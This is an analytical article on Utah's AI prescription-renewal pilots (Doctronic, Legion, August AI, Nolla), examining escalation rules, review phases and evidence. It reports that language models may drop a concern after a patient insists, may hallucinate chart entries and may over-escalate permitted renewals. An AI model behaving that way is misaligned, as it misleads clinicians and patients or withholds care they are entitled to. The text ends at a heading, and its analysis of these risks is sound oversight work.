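Almost all the information at this stage comes from the patient. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients sometimes mention a headache or a rash when they come in for a renewal, and that a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's software asks about side effects, so a patient may well report the rash. The software is more likely to miss something a doctor would see but the patient doesn't think worth typing, such as swollen ankles.

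Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, claims that the software makes more checks than a typical visit includes. That is plausible if the alternative is a busy doctor clearing a refill queue, who may ask the patient nothing. But that doctor can often see last month's potassium result in the patient's chart, while the software relies more on what the patient remembers.

The software then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes escalation as a transfer to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service. Schedule B names no guidelines and gives no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't predict what would happen to a lisinopril patient with slight dizziness and a blood pressure of 104/62. Those signs might be harmless, or they might mean that the dose is now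 too high. The software can err at this step by applying a sound guideline to wrong facts or by using an outdated guideline. It logs every decision point, so a reviewer can trace the error later.

An approved renewal goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy, labeled as AI-generated. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor checks it before it is sent. The pharmacist can send any renewal back to a Doctronic physician, which helps with visible problems such as a clash with another drug the pharmacy has dispensed. But the pharmacist can't tell from the renewal whether it was based on a wrong answer about dizziness.

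### Rules and language models

Doctronic describes its product as a multi-agent system, in which several AI programs divide the work. Schedule B does not specify which steps use fixed rules and which use a language model, but the tasks suggest how they might be divided. A fixed rule can check whether lisinopril is on the formulary, whether the dose on the label equals the dose in Surescripts, and whether the supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days. A rule cannot easily interpret a patient's message such as "I go a bit wobbly when I get out of bed," but a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can question a patient and reason over the answers, can recognize possible low blood pressure and ask a sensible follow-up question.

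Fixed rules always give the same output for the same input, so testers can check them one by one. They fail in situations their writers did not foresee. MYCIN accepted a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient because nobody had written a rule against it. A rule for renewing lisinopril might look for a newer lisinopril prescription with a different dose. If the doctor has instead replaced lisinopril with losartan, a drug with a similar effect, the rule finds nothing. Unless another check compares the two drugs, the patient could end up taking both, which can damage the kidneys. A faulty rule causes the same error for every patient in the same situation, but correcting the rule once fixes it for all of them.

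Language models have different weaknesses. They produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely statement can be false. After a long conversation, a model might record that a patient has no allergies although the patient never answered the question. Researchers call this a hallucination. It is especially dangerous in a medical summary because "no known allergies" is such a common entry that a reviewer has no reason to doubt it.

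A language model may also change its answer to agree with the user. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. If a patient insists three times that a cough is nothing, the model may stop flagging it, whereas a rule that escalates any persistent cough would still apply.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that an outside red team, testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. This is reassuring about people seeking opioids, but less so about an ordinary patient who is afraid of running out of tablets, learns that mentioning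 a symptom delays the renewal, and leaves the symptom out next time.

Models can also be inconsistent. Their output is usually partly random, and small changes in the wording of the input can change the decision. Two patients with the same symptoms might get different decisions because one wrote "dizzy" and the other "light-headed". A tester who sees the right answer once can't assume that the next patient will get it too.

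Rules around a model limit the damage it can do. Even if a patient's arguments lead the model to order oxycodone, a rule that checks orders against the formulary will block it because the drug is not listed. But many safety rules depend on facts that the model has to extract first. A rule that escalates every pregnant patient works only if the model identifies "my period is six weeks late" as a possible sign of pregnancy. Otherwise the rule will not fire, even if it is written correctly.

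Doctronic also uses a second language model to review every conversation, and software that checks for departures from medical guidelines. The second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model makes a serious error in 1 conversation in 100. If the second model independently misses a tenth of those errors, 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error that it missed. If it misses half of them because both models were trained on similar text, the figure is 1 in 200.

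### What Doctronic may renew

Doctronic's software may issue only 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle a controlled substance. Patients must also see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

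The original formulary had 192 entries, from acetaminophen to vitamin E. Americans can buy quite a few of them, such as melatonin and loratadine, without a prescription. Mistakes are much more dangerous with others, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Wrongly approving a renewal of either drug could contribute to a severe bleed, and wrongly refusing one could contribute to a stroke.

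The state has since removed two entries, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One was butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, listed as part of a headache remedy with acetaminophen and caffeine. The other was flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. If nothing else has changed, 190 entries remain. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the office extended it.

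Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had also raised concerns about other drugs. In its May memorandum, the office proposed that before every renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about signs of bleeding, symptoms of a possible brain haemorrhage, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and patients would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The software could no longer renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone in which the dose falls over time. It would need a blood test on file to renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts.

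The office's published list of contract changes includes the two removals but not these safeguards. But slides from the State of Utah mention a clarified process for certain drugs, so the state may have adopted some of the safeguards.

The chlorthalidone proposal also undercuts one of the office's main arguments. The memorandum says the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so compulsory access to health records would improve safety only modestly. But the formulary includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test, and metformin, which doctors may have to reduce or stop when the kidneys fail. The memorandum itself lists thyroid and kidney tests among the useful information that Surescripts lacks. The formulary leaves out some drugs that need close monitoring, but it includes others for which a recent test result could change the decision.

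### Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health

Utah has authorized three other companies to prescribe with software. Legion Health and August AI handle only renewals, while Nolla Health also writes first prescriptions.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewal | Renewal | Renewal | First prescription and renewal |
| Drugs | 192 entries at first, two since removed | Psychiatric maintenance drugs | About 148 drugs for chronic conditions | Eight topical acne drugs |
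| Examples of exclusions | Controlled substances, injections | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Controlled substances | Oral drugs, hormones, isotretinoin |

Legion renews drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. The state's formularies for renewals range from about 20 to about 200 drugs, and since Doctronic and August AI both have well over 100, Legion's must be the one with about 20. No blood test measures depression, so psychiatrists, like the software, rely heavily on what patients report. Working from patients' answers is therefore less of a disadvantage for software here than it is with blood pressure, although software can't notice that a patient looks exhausted or speaks unusually fast.

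The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists conditions that make Legion's software escalate immediately, including suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Doctronic's formulary also includes SSRIs, such as sertraline and escitalopram, but Schedule B describes Doctronic's escalation triggers only in general terms, such as conflicting information or clinical complexity. Explicit conditions are easier to test because an evaluator can write a hundred conversations that hint at mania and count how many the software escalates.

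August AI would verify identity, check each request against Surescripts, and screen for drug interactions, missed refills and suicidality, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its formulary starts with lower-risk drugs. Utah announced the pilot on October 5, 2026, but FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that companies must notify the state before they begin. News coverage in early November still described the service as planned.

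Nolla began issuing prescriptions on the day of the announcement. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay about $5 a month for its app, fill in a medical questionnaire that takes 10 to 15 minutes, and photograph their face from five angles. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the software then rates how oily the skin is, scores the acne from clear to severe, weighs the score against the patient's health details, and selects one of eight topical medicines, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

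Fixed rules then exclude some patients. The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment. Dermatologists normally use this scale in whole numbers from 0, for clear skin, to 4, for severe acne. Here a model estimates the score from photographs, so if bad lighting lowers the score of a severe case from 4 to 3.4, the rule will let it through. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla asks for photographs in different lighting. This should make such errors less likely.

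Unlike a renewal program, Nolla's software has to make the diagnosis itself. It could mistake rosacea, which also causes red bumps on the face, for acne, and choose a cream that irritates the skin further. Nolla's short list of drugs limits the harm such a mistake can do. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, all of which the patient can see. Patients also report their progress every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. Few of the drugs on Doctronic's list have effects that are this easy to see, so Nolla's decision, though harder, may carry less risk than renewing a blood thinner.

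### The study of 500 telehealth cases

Doctronic's main evidence in its application to Utah was the study *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, whose authors include both of the company's founders. It compared the software with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company reported finding no clinical hallucinations. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the software better in 36.1% of them, but the company's proposal omits how they judged the rest.

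The software and the clinician agreed on the diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. They gave different diagnoses in about 95 cases but different treatment plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases they disagreed about what was wrong and still agreed on what to do. Agreement on treatment was so high partly because different urgent care conditions can have the same treatment. A cold and a mild sinus infection, for example, can both lead to rest and a painkiller. The test of MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar result, because one antibiotic covers many bacteria.

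Finding no hallucinations in 500 cases is a good sign but does not rule them out. When no events have been observed, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of their rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of cases. Here that limit is 0.6%, or up to 600 hallucinations in 100,000 renewals.

Even a flawless result in urgent care would be little evidence of how well the software handles renewals. Unlike an urgent-care patient, someone who wants more lisinopril may have no complaint. The evidence against renewing the drug is often a test showing declining kidney function or a note from another clinic, and a consultation about a sore throat does not test whether the software would detect that such a document is missing.

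A program can also easily agree with doctors most of the time if most requests deserve approval. Suppose that for 3 in every 100 renewal requests, there is a good reason to stop the drug that the request doesn't show. A program that approved everything would agree with a careful doctor 97% of the time and miss all three problems.

Nolla's software agreed with doctors in a comparable share of cases, more than 96%, in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. This figure also comes from the company itself, but it at least concerns the condition that the software treats. A more informative test of Doctronic's software would use renewal requests with known hidden problems, such as a drug that another doctor had stopped, and count how many the software approved.

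## Which cases the system keeps and which it hands to a person

A system that misses a hidden problem does little harm if it still passes the case to a doctor. Three layers of checks determine whether the system or a person handles a case: eligibility rules, hard stops, and escalation when the system's confidence is low.

### The three layers

Eligibility rules exclude whole groups of patients from the start. Doctronic's software accepts only people in Utah who already have a prescription for a drug on its formulary. August AI's pilot covers stable adults on maintenance drugs, according to Holland & Knight. A program can easily check a patient's age or a drug's name, but stability is harder to check because a patient who feels well may not count last month's change of dose as instability.

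A hard stop ends the automated process as soon as a specified fact turns up, whatever the other answers are. Legion's hard stops include suicidality, signs of mania and pregnancy. A patient who has taken the same antidepressant without trouble for ten years still goes to a clinician if she is pregnant. Hard stops suit facts that nearly always call for individual judgment, because estimating the risk in each case would rarely change the decision.

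A date can also trigger a hard stop, even if the patient has noticed nothing wrong. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that to have their blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands checked.

The third layer is for problems that nobody listed in advance. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software escalates when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Information conflicts, for example, when the label lists two metformin tablets a day but the patient reports taking one. A doctor may have lowered the dose, or the patient may be forgetting the evening tablet.

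Patients can also escalate a case by asking for a physician, and pharmacists can do so by sending a renewal back. Patients who feel uneasy about a drug may well ask, but those who mainly want their tablets have little reason to.

### Setting the threshold

For the cases that pass the first two layers, the software should escalate when the expected harm of deciding alone exceeds the cost of a human decision:

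p × H > C

The software should refer a case to a person when p, the probability that the automated decision is wrong, exceeds C/H. H is the harm if the decision is wrong, and C is the burden of a human decision, including any harm from the delay. If a wrong renewal is 100 times as bad as a referral, the software should refer any case with a risk of error above 1%. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

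The 1% threshold assumes that the clinician would catch every error. If clinicians catch only half of them, a referral prevents half as much harm, and the threshold rises to 2%. The rule also has the awkward effect of giving the least human review to the patients with the worst access to doctors. C is higher where doctors are scarce and waits are long, so the software should keep more cases there.

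Suppose 1,000 people ask for renewals and 30 of them have a problem that makes renewal dangerous. The software estimates the risk of each request. The last two columns give a weighted total of referrals and missed dangers, counting each referral as 1 and each missed danger as either 10 or 100.

| Escalate above | Cases escalated | Dangers missed | Needless referrals | Total cost, missed danger = 10 | Total cost, missed danger = 100 |
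|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 400 | 2 | 372 | 420 | 600 |
| 5% risk | 180 | 6 | 156 | 240 | 780 |
| 20% risk | 60 | 15 | 45 | 210 | 1,560 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 1% prevents 13 missed dangers but adds 327 needless referrals. That trade-off is worthwhile for a blood thinner but not for a hay fever tablet, so a single threshold for about 190 drugs would be too strict for some and too lax for others. According to FOX 13, August AI's formulary grades drugs by risk, which would allow separate thresholds.

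### Utah's first five months

Doctronic's pilot began without published data on renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded such data first. In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which correspond to the following counts per 1,000 requests.

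| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 (found it overcautious) | 280 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the software's renewals. The table shows that they thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more information than the software had collected. The software escalated 193 of these (75%) and renewed the other 65. It also escalated 87 (12%) of the 742 requests that physicians would have renewed.

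A second physician reviewed the renewals for which the first had wanted more information, and usually saw no need for it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of recommended renewals. That leaves about 22 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests instead of 65, and on that count the gate caught 90% of the cases that needed a person. But the 97% is lenient, because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Some of the 655 renewals the first physician approved might also have failed a second review.

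The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic. More importantly, they judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug, the physician reading the conversation would not know about it either, and the case would count as agreement.

The figures also don't measure harm. A physician may want a blood test before renewing even if the patient has not been injured, and an approved renewal may still have hurt someone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its software and the physicians disagreed as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but a physician still had to authorize every prescription at that stage, so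 patients had not yet been exposed to the software's unsupervised mistakes. Later data, which the state is still reviewing, include 13 renewals that two physicians flagged over safety, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state called overcaution appropriate in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. The state is right to wait, because if Doctronic only raises the threshold, the software will keep some of the 193 cases that belonged with a doctor along with the 87 that did not. To remove only the needless referrals, Doctronic would have to give the software better information. For example, the software escalated some cases because the patient needed new laboratory work. If a recent result already exists, access to it could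 settle some of those cases without a doctor.

### Facts the software never receives

The gate's main weakness is missing information, because all three layers depend on what the software is given. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). They point out that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

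A patient might be taking spironolactone, a drug on Doctronic's formulary that can raise potassium enough to disturb the heartbeat. A laboratory found a dangerously high potassium level yesterday, but the clinic has not yet called the patient. The patient truthfully answers that they had the test and feel fine, and the software puts the risk at 0.5%. A doctor who saw the result would stop the drug immediately.

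A more cautious threshold would not help this patient, because 0.5% is below even the strictest threshold in the example above. Checking for conflicting information would not help either, because nothing the patient said conflicts with the pharmacy data. Software can respond to uncertainty only if something in its data indicates a problem.

One remedy is to escalate a case when an important fact is missing. The state's proposal to require a blood test on file for chlorthalidone would do this. It would cause many needless referrals, because most of the missing results would have been normal, but it would catch patients like the one on spironolactone. However, designers can require only the facts they thought of, such as a potassium result, so a rule cannot require a letter from a specialist whom the patient has not mentioned.

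The state's own memorandum gives an example involving psychiatric drugs. A patient on an SSRI may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription and may not mention it. If the patient shows no signs of mania at renewal, a hard stop for mania will not trigger, even though a psychiatrist would want to know about the diagnosis before renewing the prescription.

### When the public supplies the facts

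A randomized study gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost in the exchange between a patient and a language model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used ten scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

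| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who didn't use a language model chose the right level of care about as often as people who did, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

Only part of this loss would affect prescribing software. The models mentioned a relevant condition to participants in 66% to 73% of cases, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Prescribing software avoids that problem because it acts on its own conclusion. The fall from about 95% to about 70% would still matter, because it happened while the model was getting the facts from the patient.

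Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. The models also misread some messages. Two participants described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

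The study used models from 2024, which were much weaker than current ones. Participants also chatted freely, whereas Doctronic's software works through a set list of topics, which should draw out more information. But the study was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had every relevant fact in writing, while a real patient may not know their potassium level.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would get wrong. A company can easily test its hard stops on hundreds of simulated conversations, but a good score may be a poor guide to how the stops perform when frightened or hurried people type the answers.

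### Recognizing an emergency

Some prescription renewal requests turn out to be emergencies. A patient who mentions swollen lips while renewing lisinopril may be having a reaction that can close the throat. That patient needs emergency care within minutes, so a telehealth appointment later in the week would be too late. The closest evidence on how well software recognizes such cases comes from tests of general health chatbots.

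In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that tells users how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke. In the asthma case, its responses mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but discounted this, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

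*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the 52%. The study ran the same 60 cases through six leading models in four formats and found that the figure was not stable across models. Much of the result depended on making the chatbot choose from a four-point scale when it would normally reply in prose. This is a good objection to using the figure as a measure of ordinary chatbots, but it has less force for prescribing software, which must also end every conversation with one of a few fixed outcomes.

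Later tests found lower but still substantial error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy and generally recognized the cases that needed immediate care. But half the cases in that test were emergencies, and a program for renewals would see very few. If 2 requests in 1,000 are emergencies and the software misses 16% of them, it will miss about 32 emergencies in every 100,000 requests.

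The pilots rely on suicidality as a trigger for handing a case to a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed its crisis message in all 16 variants without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 with normal results. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a 2026 test of three chatbots, the best gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases. It is safer to ask every patient directly about suicidal thoughts and apply a fixed rule to the answer, although some patients who have such thoughts will deny them.

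The vanishing crisis message also complicates the case for giving software more data. In the same study, adding laboratory results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by reducing false alarms in mild cases. In emergencies, undertriage rose from 47% to 56%, though this difference could be due to chance. More data should help on the whole, but a normal result must never cancel a hard stop.

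### When no clinician is available

During the first five months, patients got a telehealth appointment if Doctronic's software declined their renewals, according to a state data sheet quoted by Human Progress. In its proposal, Doctronic promises immediate attention from a physician in urgent cases but sets no deadline for the rest. If nobody can take the case in time, the software can refuse the renewal, arrange a short bridging supply at the old dose, or direct the patient to emergency care. The right choice depends on the drug and the reason for the escalation.

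| Request | Refuse | Bridging supply | Emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loratadine for hay fever, unclear allergy history | Little harm | Little benefit | Unnecessary |
| Sertraline, last tablet today, possible interaction with a minor new drug | Risks withdrawal symptoms and relapse | Usually the best choice | Unnecessary unless the patient is in crisis |
| Lisinopril, swollen lips | Stops the drug but leaves the patient in danger | Could be fatal | Needed at once |
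| Apixaban, black stools that suggest bleeding | Raises the risk of a stroke | Could make the bleeding worse | Needed at once |

A bridging supply works well when harm builds up slowly. If the risk grows steadily with time, seven days of tablets expose the patient to less than a tenth of the risk of a 90-day renewal. A short supply gives no such protection against an allergic reaction, because the next tablet could set one off.

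The shortest renewal under Doctronic's agreement is 30 days, so the agreement does not provide for a seven-day supply. Utah's pharmacy rules do allow a pharmacist to give an emergency refill, which can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, if the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has the prescription on file. The software could send the patient to that pharmacist with a note explaining why it escalated the case. Without the note, the pharmacist might supply a drug that the software withheld for good reason. Somebody also has to limit the number of bridging supplies, or a patient could rely on them for a year without a doctor looking at the case.

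A patient who is told to go to an emergency department may not go. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients a triage tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may not have needed to. But when a patient has swollen lips or black stools, the company needs somebody to phone within minutes and find out whether the patient has gone.

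## Withdrawing the human reviewer in stages

Escalation rules miss some dangerous cases, so Utah's pilots begin with clinicians reviewing every decision before it takes effect. After a set number of cases, they review every decision only after it takes effect, and later they review just a sample. Whether it is safe to reduce review depends on how much reviewers can learn from the early cases.

### Three schedules

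Doctronic's schedule comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), Legion's from a fact sheet by the same office, and Nolla's from HealthDay.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one: review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Phase two: review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
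| Phase three: review of a sample | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement rate needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | HealthDay mentions none |
| Phase reached | Phase one, as of October 2026 | The fact sheet does not give it | Began phase one on October 5, 2026 |

Legion must reach a fixed agreement rate before its clinicians step back. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, including the share of requests the software approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no score the company must reach. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical licensing board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two. Officials will have to decide what that means once they have the results. They could hold the pilot back over a single grave error that a percentage would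 hide, but they could also accept results they would have called inadequate beforehand without outsiders being able to tell.

HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight in its renewal pilot, so reaching a certain number of cases is not enough.

Nolla's smaller numbers are defensible for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. With weekly reviews in phase two, a patient might use an unsuitable cream for several days before a physician notices, but the same delay with a blood thinner could be fatal. Doctronic's agreement also sets no number of phase-two errors that would bring back prior review, although the state may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

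### Patients or drug classes

Doctronic's agreement requires physician review for the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same number. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the software may work alone in that class. In April, Deseret News (2026) described a stricter rule, under which the software had to complete 250 renewals in all nine classes before leaving phase one. It had not yet done so.

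The agreement's formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health, so the press reports probably describe a real rule. At 250 renewals per class, the total is 2,250. The office's director can amend the company's proposal in writing, and an amendment may have changed the unit. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists changes to the pilot in areas like health records, liability terms and outside checks on the data, but none to the number of cases.

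Whether physicians review 250 renewals in total or 250 for each type of drug matters because some drugs are much more dangerous than others. Suppose the software wrongly renews 1 in 100 blood thinner prescriptions and makes no other mistakes, and that blood thinners account for 4% of renewals. The first 250 renewals then include about 10 for blood thinners, and there is a 90% chance that all 10 are correct. If physicians instead review 250 blood thinner renewals, the chance that they find no mistake falls to 8%.

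Doctronic's slow progress also suggests that the stricter count applies. AP reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that it was still in phase one. In October, the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) described doctors approving every recommendation. The service had received 2,317 requests by the end of September, almost certainly from far more than 250 patients.

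Accounts of phase two differ as well. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If each patient had one renewal, physicians would review 100 cases instead of 1,000.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no serious error. If the software makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of such a clean record is:

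(1 − p)ⁿ

Software that endangers one patient in every 1,000 would have a 78% chance (0.999 multiplied by itself 250 times) of getting through the 250 cases in phase one without endangering anyone.

The same formula underlies the rule that, after a series of cases with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is three divided by the number of cases. For 250 cases, that is about 1.2%.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
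|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, phase one) | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic or Legion, phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, both phases) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic or Legion, both phases) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The phases are good at catching plainly bad software but much less good at finding rare errors. If 1 renewal in 50 were dangerous, physicians would almost certainly see at least one such case among the first 250. But even after 1,250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.24%, which would mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

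These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, a review of 250 cases gives about as much evidence as a perfect review of 150, and the highest plausible rate of serious errors rises from 1.2% to 2%. None of the benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement measures how many errors the reviewers miss.

Adding the two phases together also assumes that the software stays the same. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and for training on patients' outcomes. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. The count should restart after a major change, because 250 clean cases with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

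### Legion's pass marks

An agreement rate above 98% in 250 requests allows Legion at most 4 disagreements, since 5 would bring the rate to exactly 98%. A rate above 99% in 1,000 requests allows at most 9.

Luck can affect the result of the first test. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would produce 7 or 8 disagreements in an average batch of 250, but it has a 13% chance of producing 4 or fewer and so passing. If the company could try again with a new batch after each failure, three attempts would raise that chance to about 34%. Software with a true rate of 98.5%, which meets the standard, would still fail about one time in three.

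Phase two is much harder to pass by luck. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would produce about 30 disagreements in 1,000 requests, and the chance that it would produce 9 or fewer is negligible. However, the pharmacies have already received the prescriptions by the time the disagreements are found.

Doctronic's software would have failed Legion's first test. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals in the first five months, which is about 22 disagreements per 250 renewals. Even the 97% agreement that the company cites would mean 7 or 8. The comparison is a little unfair because Legion handles about 20 psychiatric drugs, while Doctronic handles about 190 drugs for conditions from asthma to gout, which gives physicians more to disagree about.

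A company can also raise its agreement rate by having the software escalate more of the difficult requests. This makes patients safer, but the software then passes the test based on the easiest cases, and the result no longer applies if the company later has it decide harder ones.

### Why agreement is not safety

Reviewers who see only the facts that the software collected will miss the facts it failed to collect. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a recent test result that rules out renewal, and neither the software nor the physician sees it. The physician could agree with every renewal, giving an agreement rate of 100%, even though 1 renewal in 100 was dangerous.

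The state's slides list better access to health records among the changes to the Doctronic pilot. Better access would make the reviews more informative if the physicians also see the records, including those the software could not obtain.

Even with complete records, doctors and software can make the same mistake. Both may follow an outdated guideline, or keep recommending a drug just because the patient has taken it for years. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may also accept it too readily.

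The reviewers' employer matters too. Doctronic's own physicians produced the early results. Even if they are honest, they may find it easier to approve a borderline renewal than to keep asking for blood tests in a service that promises speed. Nolla has a better arrangement, because a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee its reviews.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose programs A and B each have 4 disagreements in 250 cases. In all four of program A's disagreements, physicians wanted a more recent blood pressure reading, while program B's included renewing apixaban for a patient with signs of internal bleeding. Both programs score 98.4% and pass Legion's first test. If program A had 6 such minor disagreements, it would fail, although it would still be much safer than program B.

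Doctronic already rates disagreements by risk, and Utah could make those ratings part of the test. For example, it could require the pilot to return to prior review after any disagreement rated severe, until the company has found and fixed the cause.

Routine reviews are also unlikely to reveal weaknesses that appear only under deliberate misuse. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported potential vulnerabilities of this kind after outside adversarial testing of Doctronic's system.

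### How 91% became 97%

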